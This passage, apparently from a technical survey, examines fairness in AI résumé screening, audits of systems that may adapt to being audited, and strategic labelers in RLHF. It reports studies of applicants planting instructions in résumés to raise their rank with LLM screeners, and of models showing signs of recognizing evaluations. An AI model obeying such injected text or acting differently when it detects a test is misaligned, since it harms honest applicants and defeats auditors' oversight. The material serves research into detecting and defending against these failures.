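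They call one tool better than another if, under every scoring program that rewards better features, its rewrite of any résumé is at least as likely to reach any threshold. An applicant whose original résumé falls short is hired only if the rewrite passes. This happens with probability $p$ in the privileged group, which has the better tool, and $u$ in the other group, which has the weaker one, and $p \ge u$ by definition. If the original résumé already passes, the tool makes no difference. Averaging over all qualified applicants shows that the privileged group's acceptance rate is at least as high as the other group's, so any violation of equal opportunity favors the privileged group.

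The theorem determines the direction of the gap but not its size. The gap is zero if, for instance, the free tool is as good as the paid one.

### Giving everyone a second ticket

The employer can't correct for this by setting separate thresholds, because it doesn't know who used which tool. Cohen and colleagues propose what they call the two-ticket scheme, in which the employer rewrites every résumé with its own language model and accepts the applicant if either the submitted or the rewritten version passes.

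Let $h$ be the chance that the employer's rewrite passes. Since a rewrite redraws the style from scratch, its success is independent of the applicant's own attempt. Someone in the privileged group whose original résumé falls short is rejected only if both attempts fail, which has probability $(1-p)(1-h)$. The same holds for the other group with $u$ in place of $p$, so the gap between them is

$$(1-h)(p-u).$$

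Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and $u$ is 0.4, a gap of 0.4. If the employer's rewrite passes 80% of the time, the chances of acceptance become 0.96 and 0.88, and the gap shrinks to 0.08. Both applicants are better off, and the one with the weaker tool gains more.

If the employer makes $n$ rewrites of its own, the gap is $(1-h)^n(p-u)$, which in the example is about 0.003 for three rewrites. By the paper's $n$-ticket theorem, as $n$ grows, each applicant's outcome approaches a fixed decision that depends on their résumé and the employer's model but not on their group. The applicant is eventually accepted if $h$ is above zero, and otherwise gets in only if the original résumé passes.

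The chance of acceptance can converge slowly for applicants with poor odds. Someone whose résumé passes in 1% of rewrites needs about 300 rewrites for a 95% chance of acceptance.

Applicants could do something similar themselves with Resume Matcher, which is open source, by generating several drafts, scoring each one and submitting the best. If the drafts were independent, five attempts would raise the chance from 0.4 to 0.92 with the weaker tool and from 0.8 to almost 1 with the better one. The gap would fall to 0.08 without the employer's help, but only among applicants who knew how to do this and had a program that scored résumés as the employer did.

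### A test with 520 résumés

Cohen and colleagues tried the two-ticket scheme on the résumés of 260 project managers and 260 designers, counting each person as qualified only for a job in their own occupation. They assigned people to the two groups at random. The privileged group and the employer both used GPT-4o. The table shows the share of each group's qualified applicants accepted without and with the scheme, and the gap between the groups in percentage points.

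| Other group's tool | Job | Qualified applicants accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| None | Designer | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Project manager | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Designer | 33% → 36% | 0 → 1 |

The scheme helped most when the other group had no AI. When that group used GPT-4o-mini, there was little or no gap to close. OpenAI offered GPT-4o-mini for free when the paper appeared, and GPT-3.5 had been the free model before it. The size of the problem therefore depends on how far free tools lag behind paid ones, which changes with every release.

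Even with the scheme, the employer rejected most qualified applicants. For the project management job, it classified only 56% of people correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Screening this inaccurate is a poor way to choose whom to interview, even if the scheme makes it fairer.

The designer results also cast doubt on the idea that every rewrite is a fresh draw. If the groups were equally large, the averages and gaps in the table imply that acceptance rose from roughly 9% to 38% in the group without AI, but only from 36% to 39% in the group that had already used GPT-4o. As in the earlier measurements, a second rewrite by the same model had little effect, perhaps because the outcome depends mostly on the applicant's experience, or because the model changes little in its own text.

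The distinction affects the size of the remaining gap. In the example with chances of 0.8 and 0.4, independent rewrites leave a gap of 0.08. If the strong model always succeeds with the same 80% of people, and the weak one only with half of those, both groups end at 0.8 and the gap disappears. If the employer's rewrite does nothing for text that the same model has already polished, but is an independent attempt for everyone else, the privileged group stays at 0.8 while the other reaches 0.88.

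### Where the scheme could fail

The employer in the model must never accept an unqualified person, so it sets its threshold at the highest score that any unqualified applicant could reach with any available tool, and accepts as many qualified people as that allows. Without this restriction, extra rewrites also help unqualified applicants. Suppose each rewrite gives an unqualified applicant a 5% chance of passing. With one rewrite by the applicant and one by the employer, the chance is almost 10%. With one by the applicant and ten by the employer, it is 43%. With unlimited rewrites, the employer would accept everyone, so the groups would be equal.

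Perfect screening is hard even when nobody manipulates their résumé. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and many of the other models they tested scored below 95%. Models did worse when the two résumés were more alike. When the candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one even though they could choose neither.

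The proof that one extra ticket narrows the gap requires the employer to keep the same threshold. Cohen and colleagues guarantee this if the employer's model is no better than the privileged group's, because it then can't raise any unqualified applicant's score above what the privileged group's model could already produce. But their $n$-ticket theorem assumes an employer's model at least as good as the privileged group's. Both conditions hold only if the two models are equally good, as in their experiment. An employer that buys a better model than the privileged group's may have to raise its threshold, and could then reject some people it used to accept.

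The threshold moved somewhat even in the paper's own tests. In one test for the project management job, it rose from 84.3 to 86.1 when the employer added its rewrite. When the tests also varied who belonged to which group, the rise was only about half a point. The paper calls the differences small and not significant, but the confidence intervals it reports exclude zero.

The $n$-ticket theorem guarantees the same outcome to people with the same original résumé. If one group's qualified members have had fewer chances to gain the experience that raises the score, no amount of rewriting closes that gap. For example, if unlimited rewrites would get 90% of qualified applicants through in one group and 70% in the other, the difference of 20 percentage points violates equal opportunity.

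In the model, submitting the higher-scoring version of a résumé is still an applicant's best choice after the employer starts rewriting, because the employer's version erases differences in style. But if polish no longer sets applicants apart, false claims about experience become more attractive. Cohen and colleagues rule these out because an employer may blacklist people who lie. Their test with the artist's résumé suggests that someone could submit a false claim without meaning to. The employer's rewrite could also invent a qualification, and the researchers checked only a sample of the rewritten résumés for this.

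The scheme also relies on a scoring program that ranks tools the same way for everybody. Resume Matcher compares words, but many employers now use language models to screen applications, so the better tool may depend on the screener.

### Screeners that prefer their own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favor résumés they wrote themselves. They collected 2,245 résumés written by people before language models became common. For each résumé, a model wrote a new opening summary based on the other sections, within length limits. The same model then compared the original summary with its own and chose the one it rated stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so differences in qualifications could not explain the choice.

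In an early version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reported that the larger models picked their own summary more than 96% of the time. But a model may write better than most job seekers. To separate a preference for the model's own text from a difference in quality, Xu and colleagues adapted equal opportunity. They treated the source of the text as the group and asked whether equally good summaries have the same chance of selection. They estimated the difference in that chance with a regression that controls for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé.

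After these controls, the major models' bias toward their own summaries over human-written ones was between 67% and 82%. This bias is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one, so the models picked their own in about 84% to 91% of comparisons. The controls may not capture everything that makes a summary good. Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge the summaries, and three models chose their own even where the judges preferred the human one, but this check covered only 30 pairs per comparison.

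Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text over Llama 3.3's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently prefer their own text to other models'.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

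Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. One tells the screener to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its substance. The other takes a majority vote between the screener and smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing. The remedies reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. (An abstract they presented at the AIES conference in 2025 reported a bias of 68% to 92% and reductions of over 60%; the later version revised both figures.) Even a reduction of 63% would lower a bias of 82% only to about 30%, so the screener would still pick its own text in 65% of comparisons.

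The two-ticket scheme might help here too. An employer that rewrote every résumé with the screener's own model would give all applicants the style the screener favors. The experiment with 520 résumés does not show whether this would work, because it used Resume Matcher, which is not a language model.

### When every applicant uses AI

Self-preference matters less if everyone has a model write for them. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV, the letter or both.

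The screeners largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, and two models small enough to run on a laptop came last. The differences were modest when screeners also saw the CV. The most favored writer then gained 0.12 points on average, compared with 0.45 when screeners saw only the letters. With both documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own.

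Small differences can still change who makes a shortlist. The researchers ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone and then added letters, written by one model for the top 25 and by another for the bottom 25. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the laptop models, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of this mismatch. About two more would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model, because adding letters reshuffles candidates with similar scores.

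Pagan and colleagues treat the laptop models as the tools of applicants who cannot pay. This probably overstates the disadvantage, since companies also offer free versions of their hosted models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o-mini. But the study did not include candidates without AI, who would probably have been further behind. Its candidates also came from public data sets and had not applied for these jobs.

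An employer can reduce the effect by choosing its screener carefully, but it has to test the screener on the same kinds of documents it will use in hiring. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine when given only letters and the least biased when also given the CV, while DeepSeek V3.2 was the most biased when given both. Much of the preference came from measurable features of the text, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. These features explained the differences in scores almost as well as which model wrote the letter, so an employer could monitor them without knowing what tools applicants used.

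### Manipulation that stops paying

Some applicants try to influence an AI screener directly by inserting text that adds no qualifications. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as more applicants do this. They had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank pools of ten invented applicants for a technical support job. The inserted text either praised the applicant or gave the screener an instruction.

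When all ten applicants were equally qualified and only one inserted text, that applicant rose about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2, whichever kind of text they used. With GPT-4o-mini, praise had little effect, but an instruction raised the applicant 2.4 places on average. The gains shrank as more applicants inserted text. With DeepSeek-V3.2, almost none of those applicants moved up once they made up about 80% of the pool.

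Part of this decline occurs simply because there are only ten places. An applicant who starts at a random position and moves to first rises 4.5 places on average. If $m$ applicants use the trick and it works perfectly, they take the top $m$ places and gain $(10-m)/2$ places on average, which is 1 place when eight applicants use it and zero when all ten do.

By the same arithmetic, a trick that no longer gives its users much advantage can still be unfair to applicants who don't use it. Gains and losses in a ranking add up to zero, so if eight of ten applicants use the trick and gain a quarter of a place on average, the other two lose a full place on average. If one group has learned the trick and another has not, these losses will fall mostly on the second group. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on applicants who inserted nothing.

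They also tested pools in which half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five. They conclude that differences in quality make manipulation less effective on average. This was true when applicants inserted praise, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 a less experienced applicant who inserted an instruction rose by 6.5 places on average, more than anyone gained in the equal pools. Crowding out therefore does little to protect qualified applicants while the trick is still rare. The experiment covered one job, two models and two short inserted texts, so the effects may be considerably larger or smaller in other hiring systems.

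Ordinary AI writing can lose its value in a similar way. A well-written application used to be a sign of ability or effort because it was hard to produce. An earlier study cited by Xu and colleagues found that algorithmic help with résumé writing increased people's chances of being hired. Pagan and colleagues describe two less encouraging results. Giving generative AI to both employers and job seekers led to more applications but not to more efficient matching. In Galdin and Silbert's analysis of the job platform Freelancer.com, widespread AI use made written applications uninformative, and employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often. Equal opportunity could still hold if such a loss fell equally on every group.

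## Audits of systems that can adapt to the audit

An employer that buys a résumé screener usually has no proof that the screener treats groups alike, so someone has to test it. In a fairness audit, an auditor sends a sample of cases to the system, compares its decisions across groups, and reports the gap with a confidence interval. The interval is also a kind of static guarantee, and it depends on assumptions about both the people in the sample and the system.

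### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor submits $n$ randomly chosen people from each of two groups to a lender's system. The variance of each measured acceptance rate is at most $0.25/n$, so the measured gap is within 0.05 of the true one with about 95% confidence if

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}} \le 0.05.$$

This requires 769 people per group under the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but requires 1,476 people per group if the auditor applies it to the difference between the rates, or 3,506 if the auditor bounds each rate separately and adds the errors.

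If the system accepts 45% of the 769 people in one group and 38% of the 769 in the other, the gap is 7 points, with an interval from about 2 to 12. The auditor can conclude that the acceptance rates differ, but not that the gap exceeds a limit of 5 points. If the true gap were 5 points, an audit of this size would produce an interval that excludes zero only about half the time. To detect such a gap four times out of five, the auditor would need about 1,570 people per group.

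A random sample of applicants must be larger when one group is small. If one applicant in ten belongs to the minority, the auditor needs about 4,270 people in total for a margin of 0.05, compared with 1,538 when the auditor picks equal numbers from each group.

### The audited system and the deployed one

The interval describes the system that answered the auditor. If the deployed system decides differently for a share $s_0$ of one group and $s_1$ of the other, its gap can differ from the audited one by as much as $s_0+s_1$. The auditor then knows only that

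$$|\Delta_{\text{deployed}}-\hat\Delta| \le 0.05+s_0+s_1.$$

The original interval applies to the deployed system only if the system answers the auditor as it answers the public and does not change after the audit. If its answers to the auditor and the public differ for 3% of each group, the extra uncertainty is 0.06. This is larger than the sampling error, and more queries do not reduce it.

These conditions can fail without any intent to deceive, because companies update their models all the time. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. The paper also notes that regulators generally have to announce audits in advance.

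Recent language models can also show signs of recognizing tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Looking like a test is therefore a feature that a case can have or lack. If all the audit cases have it and the public's cases don't, a random sample of people is no longer a random sample of the cases the system handles in use. A model that recognizes a test may still make the same decisions, but an auditor who cannot rule out a change has no limit for $s_0$ and $s_1$. Records of decisions about real applicants are therefore safer evidence than answers about invented ones.

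### Queries that pin down the model

An auditor can choose queries so that the answers themselves restrict what the company could deploy later. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume that the auditor knows the population and the class $\mathcal H$ of models that the company uses, such as linear classifiers. The company may change its model after the audit, but the new model must come from the same class and give the same answers to the auditor's queries $S$. Let $\mathcal H_S$ be the set of models that meet this condition. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate is accurate for all of them:

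$$\max_{h'\in\mathcal H_S}|\Delta(h')-\hat\Delta| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is one group's acceptance rate minus the other's, so it lies between $-1$ and 1.

A system that can adapt to an audit can still be easy to audit. If the auditor knows that a lender applies one of 100 possible cutoffs to a credit score, the auditor can find the cutoff in seven queries by halving the remaining possibilities each time. The lender then can't switch to a cutoff that would change any decision without contradicting one of its answers. The auditor can stop sooner if all the remaining cutoffs produce nearly the same gap between groups.

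Yan and Zhang extend this idea to any finite class. For a set $V$ of models that are still possible, $\mathrm{Cost}(V)$ is the number of further queries needed in the worst case. It is zero once the gaps in $V$ differ by at most $2\epsilon$. Until then,

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V)=1+\min_x\,\max\big\{\mathrm{Cost}(V_x^{+}),\ \mathrm{Cost}(V_x^{-})\big\},$$

where $V_x^{+}$ contains the models in $V$ that accept person $x$, and $V_x^{-}$ contains those that reject the same person. The auditor picks the person whose less helpful answer leaves the least work. Yan and Zhang prove that this method needs at most $\mathrm{Cost}(\mathcal H)$ queries and that no deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer. Calculating the cost is intractable in general, even approximately. They therefore also give a randomized method that is efficient if the auditor can train models from the class under constraints.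 It needs more queries, by a factor that includes the logarithms of the numbers of models and possible cases.

An estimate that is protected against later changes to the system can take far more queries than an ordinary one. In one example, a lender rejects everyone in one group and could accept any subset of a second. If the second group has a million people, 24 random queries are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate the gap in acceptance rates to within 0.25 with 90% confidence. A manipulation-proof estimate with the same margin takes about 500,000 queries, because the lender's decision on one person reveals nothing about its decision on anyone else.

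### Models that can fit anything

The same problem affects flexible models more widely. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a class that contains every possible way of assigning decisions to people. They prove that the gaps of the models consistent with the audit span a range of exactly

$$2-(\text{share of group 0 queried}+\text{share of group 1 queried}).$$

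If an auditor queries 10% of each group, permitted changes to the model can still move the gap within a range of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. To know the gap to within 0.05 after any permitted change, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group. The range depends on how many people the auditor queries, not which ones, so no method of choosing them does better than random sampling. The same result holds when the auditor doesn't know what class of model the company uses.

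Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can match any answers on the audited cases and still make few errors elsewhere. Their printed bound is zero or negative when the auditor queries the same share of each group, so it rules out nothing in that case. A direct calculation gives a more useful result. Take two groups of equal size, and let the auditor query a share $s$ of each. If the class contains models that match the audit and otherwise separate the groups in either direction with error rate $e$, the range is at least

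$$2(1-s)(1-2e).$$

When $s$ and $e$ are both 10%, this is 1.44. The figure is a worst case, since a company is unlikely to want a model that decides almost entirely by group.

In experiments on three data sets, Godinot and colleagues audited a random 10% of the cases and measured how far the gap could still vary. It could vary more for model classes with a higher Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models can fit noise. For flexible tree-based models, it could vary over nearly the maximum range on the income and student data. For linear models, it could vary only a little on the two larger data sets, but much more on the data set of 395 students. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send queries. This applies especially to language models, which are far more flexible than any model in these tests.

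### Checking answers against other evidence

The methods so far assume that the company will keep to the answers it gives in the audit. An auditor can drop this assumption by checking whether the answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define the auditor's prior as the set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect, given what is known about the task. The auditor then checks whether the answers are fair and whether they fit the prior. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the prior gives no protection if the company knows it and it includes at least one fair model.

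They therefore study a private set of labeled cases. The auditor accepts answers as honest if they lie within a distance $\tau$ of the labels. Let $\delta$ be the distance from the labels to the nearest set of fair answers, and let $r=\delta/\tau$. The theorem assumes that an honest model is equally likely to be anywhere within $\tau$ of the labels, and that a dishonest company reports the fair answers closest to its real ones. With $n$ queries, the auditor then detects the dishonesty with probability

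$$1-\frac1{W_n}\left(\int_0^{\arccos r}\sin^n\theta\,d\theta+r(1-r^2)^{(n-1)/2}\right),\qquad W_n=\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^n\theta\,d\theta.$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, which can give a probability above 1.)

With 1,000 queries, the auditor detects dishonest answers 98% of the time if $r=0.1$, about half the time if $r=0.05$, and less than 1% of the time if $r=0.01$. If the auditor's own labels show no disparity, $r$ is zero and the method detects nothing. A hard task also weakens the method, because honest models make more errors and the auditor has to set a larger $\tau$.

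The experiments are consistent with this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used between 100 and 5,000 labeled cases to audit models that predicted employment or classified photographs. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, the disparity that could go undetected fell to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three tests they plotted, some disparity stayed undetectable.

Another approach hides from the company which answers the auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the company answers a large set of candidate cases and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that fixes the answers. The auditor then reads a random sample of them through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. If the sample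 includes at least 3,506 people from the smaller group, the gap between groups in the sample is within 0.05 of the gap in the whole candidate set, with 95% confidence. To be confident of passing, the company therefore has to give fair answers across the candidate set.

The auditor also includes $k$ verification cases for which it already knows the public answer. If the company cannot recognize these cases and a share $s$ of its answers differ from what the public receives, at least one case reveals a difference with probability $1-(1-s)^k$. For $s=0.05$, this is 23% with five cases and 92% with fifty. In the paper's calculations, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection compared with an ordinary audit. That comparison is probably too favorable, because it uses a number of altered answers that is enough to pass the audit but may not be the minimum needed. Detection remained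 unlikely when one group made up only 8% of the candidates.

The protocol hides which cases count, but not that an audit is taking place. A system that recognizes tests could treat the whole candidate set as a test. Only the verification cases link the audit to what the public receives. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) limits what the auditor learns in a different way. Each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor never sees the model's decision about any individual, which makes the model harder to copy.

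### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. The online service that lost all its group B users through retraining is an example of the danger. But the article sets no numerical limit on disparity. It also appears not to cover a lender whose rule stays fixed while applicants respond to it, even if their responses create a large disparity.

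This duty does not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Auditors need this data to know who belongs to each group they compare.

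New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if they commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (Lowenstein Sandler, *Navigating New York City's Law on Use of AI in Hiring*, 2023). The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. Disparate impact concerns differences in selection rates, so an audit can miss violations of equal opportunity.

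In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency responsible promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 the agency had more money and staff and had made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

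### One-off audits and continuous monitoring

A yearly audit can go out of date long before the next one, for instance when a better language model becomes free to applicants. An audit before launch is also limited because applicants haven't yet responded to the rule. In the fairness reversal example, such an audit would have missed the increase in the fair rule's gap from 0.32 to 0.50.

Monitoring uses the system's decisions about real applicants, so it measures the population that the rule has produced, and there is no separate test for the system to detect. Its main statistical drawback is delay. If a lender receives 50 applications a month from a small group, collecting 769 takes more than 15 months, and the rule may have changed by then.

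Frequent checks also cause false alarms. An auditor who computes a new 95% interval from fresh data each month has a 46% chance of wrongly flagging a perfectly fair system at least once over a year. Keeping that chance below 5% raises the sample needed for each check from 769 to about 1,640 people per group, unless the auditor uses sequential methods designed for continual checking.

An outside auditor must also be able to trust the company's records. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a cryptographic solution. The company commits to a model, and a verifier keeps a digital fingerprint of each query and answer while the system is in use. The company later proves that, for those queries, the gap in acceptance rates between groups was below an agreed limit. The proof covers only decisions already made. It also counts acceptances and not repayments, so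 it can't show whether qualified people in each group had the same chance of being accepted.

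## Alignment guarantees when the people giving feedback are strategic

A company can use cryptographic records to prove what its system decided, but not that the people who supplied its training data were honest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those people are labelers who compare a language model's answers, and any of them may misreport which answer they prefer to steer the model.

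### From comparisons to a model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good examples, which produces a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and labelers pick the better answer in each pair. The developer assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$ and people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

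$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

People choose equally between answers with the same reward, and pick an answer 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher. The developer fits the reward function that makes the labelers' choices most likely. In the last step, the developer trains a policy $\pi$, the model that will answer users, to maximize

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

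where the second term penalizes distance from the reference model.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. This can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. Suppose 80% of labelers pick a long answer over a short one 70% of the time, and the other 20% pick it 10% of the time. Overall, labelers pick the long answer 58% of the time, so its fitted reward is 0.32 higher than the short one's. If the reference model gave both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the long one 96% of the time.

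Halpern (2026) points out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when labelers disagree, fitting a reward also aggregates their preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on movie reviews, with a majority of labelers who wanted positive text and a minority who wanted concise text. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive text but did not make it concise.

Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts labelers into groups by their answers, fits a reward $r_u$ to each group $u$, and protects the worst-off group:

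$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\mathbb E\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This method is the counterpart of minimizing the highest group error rate in strategic classification. Its protection depends on honest feedback, because it can identify the worst-off group only from the labelers' own answers. *MPO* (2025) reports that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing them can be unstable, and it proposes a method that needs less compute.

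### One dishonest labeler

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who compare a model's answers in whatever way gets them the model they want. Each answer has known features, such as detail or warmth, and each labeler has a weight for every feature. A labeler misreports by making comparisons as if they had different weights. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The analysis assumes that labelers' true weights stay fixed, so it excludes models that learn to influence the people rating them.

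MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In a version of the paper's counterexample, a model can give a balanced answer, with 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, or a dry one, with 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. Labeler 1 values only detail, at 1 per unit, and labeler 2 values detail and warmth at 0.5 per unit each.

| | Value of balanced answer | Value of dry answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
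| Labeler 2, honest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labelers are honest, the value to the worse-off labeler is 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0.375 for the dry one, so the model gives the balanced answer. If labeler 1 falsely claims a weight of −1 on warmth, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, and the model gives the dry answer, which labeler 1 actually prefers. If the model can mix the two answers, it gives the dry one four times out of seven, and labeler 1 still gains. The method protects whoever appears worst off, so a labeler can gain by appearing worse off than they are.

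Methods that maximize total welfare give labelers a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one labeler can make such a method almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose each labeler can put a weight of at most 1 on any quality of an answer. Four labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.25 each, and a fifth puts a weight of 1 on some other quality. Answer A has almost a full unit of accuracy, so its total value is almost 1. Answer B has only 0.01 units of what the fifth labeler wants, plus slightly more formality than A has accuracy. Nobody cares about formality, but if the fifth labeler claims a weight of 1 on it, the method chooses B, and total welfare falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The loss is this large because the other labelers' preferences are weak. If each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, they would outvote the fifth.

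Labelers never state their weights, but they can exaggerate them through their choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler with a weight of 0.2 on a feature picks the answer with one more unit of that feature 55% of the time. They can imitate a weight of 1 by picking it 73% of the time, and no single choice looks dishonest.

Ordinary RLHF with one pooled reward is also vulnerable to labelers who misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result that this method implicitly acts like a Borda count, which scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. If three of five labelers rank the answers A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C and one ranks them B, C, A, then A and B each win seven comparisons. If one of the labelers who rank A first pretends to prefer C to B, B wins only six and A comes out ahead.

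### The price of strategyproofness

A developer could require a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. For five labelers that is 20%, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats a training method as a voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule without randomness that can select at least three outcomes and never gives a voter a reason to lie must be a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favorite. In the proof, a single prompt has several possible answers, each with its own feature. Every labeler values their favorite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method is then a strategyproof voting rule over the answers, so it must either follow one labeler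 or have at most two answers it can ever choose.

- If it follows labeler 1, suppose that labeler ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost $k$.
- If it can choose only two answers, everyone may agree that two others are best. The method's choice is then worth almost nothing.

Randomizing doesn't help. Gibbard later proved that a randomized strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two outcomes. Suppose the labelers all have different favorites but share a second choice. A dictatorship never picks that second choice. If there are enough possible answers, the rules limited to two outcomes almost never pick at least one of them, and that answer could be the shared second choice. The result is then again worth about 1 instead of almost $k$.

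If no answer has a negative value for anyone, a lottery achieves the $1/k$ guarantee. The developer picks a labeler at random and uses that person's favorite answer. Each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of getting at least as much as the best compromise would give them.

### Taking the median

A median limits the influence of any one labeler. Suppose four labelers have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and a fifth has +0.2. The sum is −0.2, so a model that maximizes total welfare avoids the feature. If the fifth labeler reports +1 instead, the sum becomes +0.6 and the model uses the feature as much as it can. The median is −0.1 in both cases.

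But the median ignores how strongly people feel. If three labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and two give it +1, the sum is +1.7 but the median is −0.1. The model therefore avoids a feature that two people want badly and three only slightly dislike.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' pessimistic median method first estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error. For every combination of weights within those margins, it then takes the labelers' median weight for each feature. It scores each policy using the least favorable set of medians and picks the policy with the highest score.

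Let $n$ be the number of comparisons per labeler, $d$ the number of features and $\delta$ the chance of failure. Up to a constant, labeler $i$ can gain at most

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting. The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some policy the model could adopt. Every such policy counts, not just the best one, because a dishonest report might lead to any of them.

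If everyone is honest, average welfare falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

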